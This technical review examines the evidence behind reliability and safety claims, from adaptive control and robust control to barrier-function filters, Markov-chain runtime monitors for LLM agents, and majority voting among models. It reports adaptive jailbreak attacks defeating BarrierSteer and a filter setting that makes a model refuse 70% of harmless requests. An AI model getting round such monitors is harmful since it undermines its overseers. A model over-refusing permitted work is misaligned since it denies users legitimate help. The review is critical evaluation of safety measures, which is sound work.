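The simplest case, with a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3, can be worked out by hand. Let K = −kᵧ, the strength of the feedback, which started at 0.65. The measured output stays close to 3/(1 + 2K), and K grows at a rate equal to the square of that output, so (1 + 2K)³ increases by 54 every second. This drift would be harmless on the modelled plant, which is stable for every positive K. With the lag, the loop becomes unstable when K passes 17, which takes about 800 seconds. Meanwhile the measured output falls from 1.3 to below 0.1, so someone who watched only the output would think the controller was improving. With half the disturbance,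 the failure would take four times as long but would still happen.

### The dispute and the repairs

The paper's claims became milder over time. In a report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms could not be considered "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. They also thanked two colleagues for finding errors in their earlier simulations. In the 1985 version, they accepted using the algorithms where a backup controller or another safeguard could guarantee stability.

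Rohrs and colleagues blamed two parts of the adaptation loop whose output can grow without limit relative to their input. Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, disagreed in a commentary printed after their paper. He argued that a constant command provides only enough information to determine one gain. If the controller adjusts two, many pairs of gains produce the same steady output, and a disturbance can push the controller through these pairs until it reaches an unstable one. A sufficiently strong and slow sinusoidal command would determine both gains, and the lag would then do no harm. Following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", Åström recommended monitoring how informative the input is, and adding test signals or switching adaptation off when it is not informative enough.

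The two explanations are compatible, and the argument led to new results. Two members of the original team joined Åström to write *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985). *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proved a stability condition for controllers that adapt slowly. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives a later repair that keeps the adjustable settings within fixed bounds. Its proof covers linear plants with unmodelled dynamics if the controller can measure the state. In the example with the constant disturbance, stopping K at 10 would prevent the failure. But to choose 10 rather than 30, the designer has to know something about the dynamics missing from the model.

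### Proving a property for a whole set of plants

A robust control theorem includes an explicit bound on the model's error. The engineer describes the plant as the model multiplied by (1 + Δ), where the error Δ can be any stable linear system up to a stated size, and proves stability for every such Δ. Bhardwaj's drift theorem, by contrast, covers a single equation with fixed constants.

The basic tool is the small-gain condition. A signal's size is the square root of its total energy, and a system's gain is the most by which it can multiply that size. If two stable systems feed into each other and the product p of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable. This is because a signal of size 1 comes back with size at most p after one lap and p² after two, so the sizes over all laps add up to at most 1/(1 − p).

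Take the modelled plant 2/(s + 1) with a fixed controller u = −Ky. The rest of the loop, as connected to Δ, has gain 2K/(1 + 2K). The lag in the Rohrs example is equivalent to an error with a gain of 1.16, so a bound of 1.2 includes it. The results for three values of K are:

| K | Gain of the rest of the loop | Multiplied by 1.2 | Proved stable for the set? | Stable with the Rohrs lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
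| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.14 | no | yes |
| 20 | 0.98 | 1.17 | no | no |

At K = 10 the condition fails because some plant in the set would be unstable. If Δ = −1.2, for example, the plant responds in the wrong direction with a fifth of its expected strength, and feedback with K = 10 makes its output grow without limit. The Rohrs plant doesn't behave like that, so the condition is stricter than necessary for it. An engineer who knows how the size of the error varies with frequency can apply the condition at each frequency separately, which proves this plant stable up to a K of about 17, almost the true limit. For errors in several known places, *Model Validation* (Smith and Doyle, 1992) uses a sharper measure called μ that accounts for where each error enters.

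### What data can show about the set

The proof now depends on the real plant being in the set. Waszak and Andrisani observed in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation* that most of the robust control literature simply assumes it is.

Smith and Doyle showed how to test part of the premise against data. Their test checks whether some combination of allowed model error and allowed noise could have produced exactly the recorded output from the recorded input. If no combination could, the data invalidate the model. Their method uses measurements expressed as frequencies. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, developed tractable tests that use the recorded time series directly.

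Suppose a model predicts that the steady output is twice the input, with an error of up to 20% and noise of up to 0.1. For an input of 1, the model allows outputs from 1.5 to 2.5, so a measurement of 2.7 invalidates it. A measurement of 2.3 is consistent with the model, but we can't tell from it how much of the deviation is model error and how much is noise, since a 15% error without noise would explain it, and so would a 10% error with noise of 0.1.

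Passing the test can't show that the set is large enough, because an experiment nobody has run might still invalidate the model. Suppose an engineer tests the Rohrs plant only with slow signals, at 0.1 radians per second. The error there is 1.3%, so a bound of 2% would fit every record. With that bound, the small-gain condition proves that the loop is stable for every positive K, including K = 20, at which the real loop is unstable. More slow tests would not have revealed that the error is 113% at 16.1 radians per second.

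Smith and Doyle also suggested using the test to detect faults while the plant runs. The method calculates the smallest error and noise that could explain the latest data. A slow rise in these values may indicate wear, and a jump may indicate a sudden failure.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions for language models

A barrier function b is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If a controller always keeps db/dt ≥ −αb, then b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts safe stays safe. To enforce the inequality, the controller needs a model of how the state moves, because it has to compute how its actions change b.

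It is unclear what the state of a language model agent should be. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the loop operates on text, which researchers convert into vectors only to measure it. The paper also argues that nobody can verify the smoothness conditions of the classical theorems for such text transformations. Recent attempts to apply these theorems therefore choose a state that is easier to analyze.

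Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use the positions of tokens inside an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its layers form a continuum, so depth plays the role of time. The dynamics come from equations and are not learned. A filter adjusts the first token, and the theorem guarantees that this keeps the last token's toxicity score at least 0.1 below a threshold.

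Singh and colleagues tested a network with two tokens. In 150 runs without disturbances, the score never crossed the threshold, and the median closest approach was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an earlier type of filter. But two runs (1.3%) broke the margin. The researchers suspect this happened because the program updates the correction in discrete steps, while the proof assumes continuous updates. They have not yet checked this with smaller steps.

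They also calculate how large a disturbance the filter can withstand, which is the kind of error set robust control requires. But no measurement supports the disturbance size they assume, and the result covers only disturbances that enter at the same point as the correction. They give a sketch, and claim no theorem, for errors in the dynamics, the kind that made the adaptive controllers fail. They state that their guarantees don't cover deployed language models.

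Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) work with real models in *BarrierSteer*. They take the state to be the vector of activations at the model's 20th layer. They learn the barrier from responses labelled safe or unsafe, giving every token the label of its whole response. They don't learn the dynamics. They assume that the correction alone determines how the vector moves over one step, but the next vector also depends on which token the program samples.

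*BarrierSteer* cut the average success rate of nine known types of attack to below 1.3% on all four models tested. An attack that adapted to the defence succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, with a standard deviation of 23 points over five runs, and between 1.6% and 25% of the time on the other models. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising the steering strength α from 0.01 to 0.3 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 1.3%, but the model then refused 70% of harmless test requests instead of 29%. Tran and colleagues say the default setting preserves the model's usefulness, although its score on a school mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0% at that setting.

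The theorem's guarantee is also weak at the default α. Once a state is unsafe, the violation is guaranteed to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens, longer than many harmful answers. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier and is not a worst-case guarantee about the text, but they give no measured bound on the one-step model's error. One could start to estimate that error by comparing the barrier's predicted and actual values after each correction, including under adaptive attack.

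Other researchers have learned a barrier over whole conversations. *TRACE* (2026) describes one such system, NBF-LLM, whose state is a vector summarising the dialogue so far. Its developers trained it on about 4,000 dialogues from four kinds of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. Those dialogues could refute the learned barrier, but they contain little information about new attacks or newer models, just as the slow tests of the Rohrs plant contained little information about conditions outside their range.

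A Lyapunov function can also be trivial. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) represents each agent by a vector and defines V as half the sum of the squared lengths. It proves that V is smooth, zero at the origin, positive elsewhere and unbounded, which is true of any such sum, whatever the vectors represent. Determining whether V falls requires evidence about how real agents' vectors change.

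The approach closest to established practice keeps the language model outside the part of the system that needs a Lyapunov function. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, defines the state as that of the physical plant and treats the model's errors as a disturbance. If the plant's ordinary controller has a property called input-to-state stability, bounded errors cause bounded deviations. For example, if dx/dt = −x + d and the disturbance d never exceeds 0.5 in size, then x eventually stays within about 0.5 of zero. The survey assumes a bound on the model's errors, but an engineer using this approach can enforce one by limiting the model's output. If a language model sets a room's target temperature and ordinary software clips the setting to between 18 and 22 degrees, the setting is never more than 4 degrees from any correct value in that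 range, whatever the model outputs.

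## Risk predictions from a Markov chain learned from an agent's records

The control theorems of the previous section need equations for how a system moves, and nobody has such equations for a language model agent. Engineers can instead record many runs and count how often the agent goes from one situation to another. The counts define a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for every move between them that depends only on the current state. During a run, engineers can use the chain to calculate how likely the run is to end badly, while there is still time to stop it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, built a monitor that does this and proved a bound on its estimation error. The proof assumes that the agent itself is a Markov chain over the states the engineers chose.

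### From records to an alarm

One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert writes three yes/no questions, called predicates: is the stove on, is the agent in the kitchen, and has it been away for ten minutes? Together, the answers make up the state. Three predicates give at most eight states, and the expert removes any that are impossible.

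The software then counts the transitions in the recorded runs. In the published example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the chain gives that step a probability of about 17%. A transition that never occurred would get a probability of zero, which a few dozen runs don't justify. The software therefore adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, a technique called Laplace smoothing. If the agent left a state 20 times and could have gone to any of four others, a state it never went to gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%.

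Next, the software calculates the chance h of ever reaching an unsafe state. This is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has finished safely. In any other state it is the average of h over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that from the kitchen with the stove on, the agent finishes with probability 0.7 and walks out with probability 0.3. Once away, it returns with probability 0.6 and stays away too long with probability 0.4. Then

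h(kitchen) = 0.3 × h(away)
h(away) = 0.4 + 0.6 × h(kitchen)

The solution is 15% in the kitchen and 49% away from it.

The operator chooses a threshold θ, and the monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below it. With θ = 0.9, the monitor would intervene while this agent was still in the kitchen, and with θ = 0.7, only after the agent had left. The monitor can halt the run, or add a warning to the prompt and let the agent decide again. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the estimated risk.

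### What the theorem covers

Let M be the true Markov chain over the chosen predicates, and let M̂ be the chain learned from the records. The theorem states that once the records contain enough visits to every state,

P(|risk in M̂ − risk in M| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated error and 1 − δ the confidence. The proof has two steps. Enough visits make every transition probability accurate to within ε/B, and errors of that size can change the risk by at most B times as much, which is ε.

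The number B measures how strongly the chain amplifies small errors, and it is large when the agent tends to remain in the same state. Suppose a car has a 0.1% chance per step of parking safely, a 0.1% chance of crashing, and otherwise stays in the same state. The probability that it eventually crashes is 50%. If the learned chain gives the crash a 0.05% chance per step instead, the predicted risk is 33%, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in one transition probability changes the answer by 17 points.

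The required number of visits to each state grows with the square of B. Wang and colleagues say that household tasks, where B ranged from 1 to 481, require 530 to 100,000 runs for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The upper figure looks too low, because when B is 481 their formula requires more than 15 million visits to each state. 100,000 runs would be enough only if every run passed through every state about 150 times.

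In driving, the state rarely changes from one control cycle to the next, and B is between 10 million and 100 million. Wang and colleagues therefore give up the uniform guarantee for driving. They use unsmoothed frequencies and rely on a weaker theorem that needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

That theorem bounds the error in the chance of failure from a run's starting state. For this purpose, the chain adds nothing to simple counting. If all the runs begin in the same state and end in success or failure, a chain fitted to plain frequencies gives exactly the share of recorded runs that failed. This is true even if the agent isn't Markov, because the counts into and out of each state have to balance. (The number 185 is also how many independent runs are needed to estimate a single probability to within ten points at 95% confidence.) But the monitor uses the risk from the middle of a run, which the chain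 can get wrong even when it gets the overall share right.

The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, too few for either guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data. They also warn that their bounds "do not cover misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction".

### Household and driving results

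The household agent used GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home. Its temperature was zero, which means that the program always takes the most probable token, so the 30 runs of a task may have been closer to copies than to independent trials. The results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
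| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting, halting at θ = 0.9, cut unsafe outcomes by 94%, from 40.63% of runs to 2.6%, but mainly because it stopped 87% of all runs. Without a monitor, every run ended in either an unsafe outcome or a completed task. If the monitor had halted the same share of runs at random, 5.3% of all runs would have ended unsafely and 7.7% would have completed the task. The chain's predictions therefore account only for the drop from 5.3% to 2.6%, which is useful but much smaller than the drop from 40.63%. Warnings worked better for most purposes, cutting unsafe outcomes by 65% while keeping 80% of the completions.

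The table also allows a rough check of the chain's probabilities. The monitor halts a run whenever the estimated risk exceeds 10%, so if the estimates were right, at most 10% of the runs it never halted would be unsafe. The share was 20% (2.60% of all runs out of 13.02%). The percentages fit a total of 192 runs, in which case 5 of the 25 runs that were never halted were unsafe. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 25 would include 5 or more unsafe runs about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that the chain understates the risk.

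The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios and was under one second in three of them. At θ = 0.7, the longest average rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so the longer warning isn't evidence that it predicted the violations. The false alarm rate on safe runs was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 0% at θ = 0.3.

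Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mostly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. They describe the probabilities as well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. However, they publish no comparison of predicted and observed frequencies.

### Whole contexts and a few predicates

Every language model is a Markov chain if the whole context is taken as the state, as Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) do in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. The next token's probabilities depend only on the context, and once the context is full the program drops the oldest token to make room, so the next context depends only on the present one. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, likewise calls a model with a context of L tokens an order-L Markov chain, meaning that the next token's probabilities depend only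 on the previous L tokens.

A model with two possible tokens and a context of up to three tokens has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. Zekri and colleagues wrote out the full table of transition probabilities for a small model of this kind. For GPT-3, they put the number of non-zero entries at about 10^9632, which is more than any set of records could fill. For an agent, the state would also have to include whatever its tools store, such as the contents of a database, because stored data affects what the next tool call returns.

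A few predicates put an enormous number of these contexts into the same state. The process over these states is guaranteed to be Markov only if all the contexts in a state have the same probability of moving to any given other state. The proof for whole contexts gives no reason to expect this.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices can reach the state "invoice open, approval recorded" by two histories. In one, it has read the invoice itself, and the chance that it goes on to make a wrong payment is 2%. In the other, it has read only a summary, and the chance is 40%. If the two are equally common, the chain gives 21% for both. An alarm set at 25% would not sound in this state, even in the runs where the risk is 40%. Recording another million runs would only make the 21% estimate more precise. The estimate also depends on the mix of histories, so it would be out of date if summaries became more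 common after testing.

The predicates in the stove example have the same defect. They record whether the agent has been away for ten minutes, but not how long it has been away before then. An agent that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are therefore in the same state and get the same risk. The driving version handles deadlines better because Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state, which distinguishes a car with one control cycle left to stop from a car with 100. The predicates still omit other relevant facts, such as how the car has been braking. Wang and colleagues name the Markov premise as a primary threat to the validity of their results, and mention delayed effects and dependence on history as ways it could fail.

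### The cost of a more detailed state

The obvious fix for the invoice agent is to add another predicate, "has read the invoice itself". But each new predicate can double the number of states that the same records have to cover.

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) measures how adding detail to the state leaves fewer examples of each decision, using a company's purchasing log with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Describing the state by the latest activity alone gave 42 states. Adding the type of item, the rule for checking the invoice, the amount of money and whether a person or a system had acted gave 668. The share of decisions with fewer than 1,000 earlier examples of the same action in the same state rose from 3.2% to 12.5%. Thirty runs of a household task provide far less data than this log, so they can't support many predicates.

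They compared predicted probabilities with outcomes in later data, which the ProbGuard experiments did not do. From the first 80% of cases, they learned the most common next action in each state. They then simulated an agent that takes that action but hands the decision to a person when the state is rare, the next step is uncertain or too much money is at stake. They ran the agent on the last 20% of cases. At one setting, the model predicted that 67.5% of the agent's own steps would match the log, and 63.7% did. It also predicted that 40.4% of whole cases would contain no mismatch, with people handling the steps passed to them, and 49.6% contained none.

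The steps went slightly worse than predicted, and the cases went clearly better. Pal and Bhattacharya explain that correct steps tend to occur together in the same cases, whereas their formula treats them as conditionally independent. Someone who checked only the step accuracy would have missed the case-level error.

The log comes from an ordinary business process, and a step counts as correct if it matches the recorded action, even if another action would have been just as good. The results are therefore evidence about the method, not about language model agents. For such agents, Pal and Bhattacharya expect that adding dialogue history or retrieved documents to the state will usually leave even fewer records for each state.

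### After the monitor intervenes

Wang and colleagues learn the chain from runs without a monitor and don't update it during use. Halting a run doesn't change the earlier steps, so the chain still applies to them. But a warning becomes part of the agent's context and can change the probability of every later step, while the monitor's risk estimates still come from runs in which the agent received no warnings.

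Intervening when a model predicts failure can make an agent less successful. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it rated a randomly chosen failing example as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while an agent based on GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%.

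Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating the three numbers in a pilot of 50 tasks, each run with and without intervention. In their pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed on 89% of the tasks, and in the full test of 202 tasks the warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

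ProbGuard has a different aim, since an unsafe run is usually worse than an unfinished one. A comparison of this kind would still show how many harmless runs its warnings spoil, and whether the warnings make any of those runs unsafe.

### Testing the premise

If the next state depends only on the present one, knowing the previous state as well shouldn't improve predictions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes fitting one chain that uses only the present state and another that also uses the previous one. It compares them by the Akaike information criterion, which is 2k − 2ℓ for a model with k adjustable parameters and log-likelihood ℓ. A lower value is better, so the second chain is preferred only if its log-likelihood is higher than the first's by more than the number of parameters it adds.

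On 30 sets of 300 synthetic runs from a true first-order chain, the procedure accepted the simple chain every time. On 15 sets generated with second-order memory, where the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one, the criterion rejected the simple chain every time. Another common check, which compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success, did not reject it in any of the 15, because a chain that merges different histories can still predict those numbers correctly. All of these runs were synthetic or came from controlled set-ups, and the paper leaves the raw records of well-known agent benchmarks for future work.

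Passing this test on a small set of records is weak evidence for the simple chain. With five intermediate states, the more detailed chain has about 150 free probabilities instead of 30. Thirty short runs contain too few transitions to estimate that many well, so the simple chain can predict better even when the earlier state matters. The test also covers only one step of history before the current state. In the stove example, the previous state shows whether the agent has just left or has been away for longer, but not whether it has been away for two minutes or nine. It is therefore worth testing whether facts about the history, such as the time since the agent left or the source it read, improve predictions on new runs. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a formal test of the Markov property for records of sequential decisions.

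A second test is to check calibration on held-out runs. The tester lets the monitor calculate risks without intervening, collects the moments when its estimate was close to, for example, 20%, and counts how many of those runs became unsafe. This can reveal errors from smoothing or too little data. But the chain for the invoice agent would pass, because 21% of the runs that reach the merged state end in a wrong payment. The 2% and 40% rates appear only when the tester separates the runs in which the agent read the invoice from those in which it read a summary.

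Engineers can check how warnings change the chain by recording new runs with the monitor switched on, learning a second chain from them and comparing its transition probabilities with the old ones. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than sampling error, the state needs another predicate, "has received a warning", or the monitor needs a separate chain for warned agents. Withholding a random half of the warnings also helps in a simulator, because a run that stays safe after a warning could be either a prevented accident or a false alarm, and the log would look the same in both cases.

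## Reliability claims that multiply probabilities or count votes

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that probability is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Engineers use this product to predict the reliability of long tasks and of chains of agents. They also rely on independence when they ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer, because independent agents rarely make the same mistake. The product underestimated the number of successful cases in Pal and Bhattacharya's purchasing log, which is a harmless error, but dependence between agents usually makes a majority vote less reliable.

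### A vote at every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a long task into its smallest steps and holds a vote on each one. MAKER keeps sending the same step to a language model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Each call contains only the instructions, the previous move and the current state, so a long history can't confuse the model.

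Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that only one wrong answer competes. (Meyerson and colleagues treat this as the worst case, since several wrong answers would split their votes.) Take any sequence of votes by which the right answer wins. It contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence by which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The second probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the first, whatever j is, so the two answers' overall chances of winning have the same ratio. The chances add up to 1, which gives

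P(right answer wins) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, raising the required lead k by one vote makes an error about 99 times rarer. The probability that a million steps all succeed is 0.36 for k = 3 and 0.99 for k = 4, and k = 6 would be enough for a billion steps.

The formula requires the model to prefer the right answer on every step, and a high average accuracy doesn't ensure that. Suppose that one step in 100,000, at random, is misleading: the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Average accuracy is still 99.0%, but the chance of completing a million steps collapses:

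| Lead k | Every step at 99% | One step in 100,000 misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 0.016% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.023% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 0.0054% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 0.0046% |

On a misleading step, a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. For large k, the task succeeds only if it contains no misleading step, which has a probability of (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or 0.0045%.

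### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them without an error, using k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model. The prompt contained the strategy, so the run tested whether the system could follow clear instructions, not whether it could find a plan.

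Before the full run, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. That is what we would expect if errors were independent, but a sample of 10,000 has only a 10% chance of including even one step of a kind that occurs once in 100,000. In the full run, if every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers, and higher still when it also repaired badly formatted ones.

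MAKER reduces these shared errors by discarding suspicious answers before they count as votes. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones, because the model tended to keep writing without making progress once it was confused. The final system discarded answers that were over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong.

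Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. Voting stops when the lead reaches three, so at least eight of the 18 must have been wrong. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, the probability of that would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so this step's own error rate was clearly much higher. In the published samples, the two wrong answers contain the same illegal move and differ only in how the resulting position is written. MAKER counted them as separate answers, and pooling them would have narrowed the right answer's lead.

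So the premise of equal error rates was false even in this very uniform task, though the run still succeeded. The run supports the weaker condition that the vote is correct on every step. If the steps count as independent trials, 1,048,575 of them without a failed vote put the failure rate below about three in a million for steps of this kind. A task with more varied steps would need its own evidence. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long process fail, and they suggest paraphrasing the prompt from vote to vote.

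### Thirteen votes and 3.4 defects per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the agent software vendor Lyzr, make a bolder claim on weaker evidence in *The Six Sigma Agent*. The title refers to a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. Their system sends each small task to five language model calls, takes the majority answer, and adds calls, up to 13, when the votes disagree. They assume that calls with different random seeds (the numbers that start the sampling) make independent errors. If each call has a 5% error rate, the binomial formula then gives a 0.116% chance that the majority of five is wrong. They report 3.4 defects per million for the version with up to 13 calls.

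That figure appears to be calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", and the paper doesn't give the number of actions tested. Supporting a rate of 3.4 per million at 95% confidence would take about 880,000 independent actions without a failure. The formula also gives 1.0 per million for 13 votes, not 3.4, and that result applies only to a system that always collects all 13. The published procedure accepts an answer once three of the first five votes agree, so by the same formula it would accept about 1,160 wrong majorities per million without collecting more votes.

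Patel and colleagues also report correlations between the agents' errors, which would be zero if the errors were independent. The correlation was 0.42 at first, 0.18 with a higher sampling temperature and about 0.08 with models from different families. One of their own theorems covers the case in which all agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and otherwise err independently:

error of the vote = (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × (error of one agent)

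At ρ = 0.08 this comes to about 4,000 defects per million, more than a thousand times the advertised figure. The paper nevertheless says that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Because of an algebra mistake, the printed formula gives one minus the tolerable correlation. For 13 votes, the theorem allows a correlation of only about 0.00005.

### Questions that are hard for every sample

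Different seeds make calls independent once the question is fixed, so the result of one call doesn't help predict the result of the next. But a reliability figure covers many questions, and some are harder than others. Suppose a model always answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and always fails the other five. A single call is wrong 5% of the time, and so is a majority of 13 votes, because the votes on each question are either all right or all wrong. If one vote is wrong, the question must be one of the five hard ones, so the other votes are wrong too.

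Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, put this into a formula. If pₖ is the model's chance of answering question k correctly and p̄ is the average over questions, the correlation between two votes is

ρ = Var(pₖ)/(p̄(1 − p̄))

This is the intraclass correlation, ρ, that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, and it is 1 in the example above. The average of N such votes is as precise as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 13 votes and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 13/4.6, or 2.8, and adding more votes can't raise it above 1/0.3, or 3.3. The effective number shouldn't go into the binomial formula, because it describes the variance of the average vote, while the error of a majority depends on how many questions the model usually gets wrong.

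Fortuna and Bertalanič measured correlations of 0.64 to 0.93, far higher than 0.3. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. At those correlations, 30 votes were worth between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. Going from two voters to 30 raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. As the team grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, and predictions based on this were within half a point of the measured accuracy on average.

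Most of these models had to state an answer before explaining it, which probably raised the correlation. Two models reasoned first regardless of the prompt. Their votes were less correlated, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a team of 30. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising the temperature lowered the correlation without making the vote more accurate, because the added variety was among wrong answers. The drop from 0.42 to 0.18 that Patel and colleagues attribute to temperature therefore doesn't show that their votes became more reliable.

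### Votes among different models

Using different models helps to the extent that they find different questions hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A committee of the best models is therefore less likely to catch its members' errors than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

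A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer didn't always win the vote, because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

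If the 15 models had erred independently at their measured rates, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Weak models, the worst of which scored only 0.577, explain why the vote can lose to the best model, but not why it fell so far below 98%.

Some shared errors come from flaws in the test. Manrique and colleagues found that one of the hardest questions contradicted itself and that others depended on a document the models never received. But there were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, far too few to account for the gap. Flawed questions can have a larger effect in other tests. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.63 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates, and it fell to 0.41 when they removed questions with implausible reference answers.

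They also used half of their questions to choose the best mixture of five models and the other half to test it. The most frequently chosen mixture had an error correlation of 0.37. It scored 83.2%, far above its members' average of 61.0% but below its strongest member's 86.8%. Mixing models therefore protects a company that doesn't know which model is best, but may reduce accuracy for one that does.

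A vote also discards the agents' reasoning. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead have a model compare the arguments where the agents diverge. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, this method picked the right answer 65% of the time, while a majority vote by definition scores zero. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the overall gain over voting was about three points.

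### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers had tried the same idea decades earlier with N-version programming, in which separate programmers each write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Reliability estimates for such systems were often based on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a simplified missile-defence program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

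On average, each program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. A majority vote of three programs, averaged over all possible trios, would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million. That is 19 times better than a single program, but if failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million.

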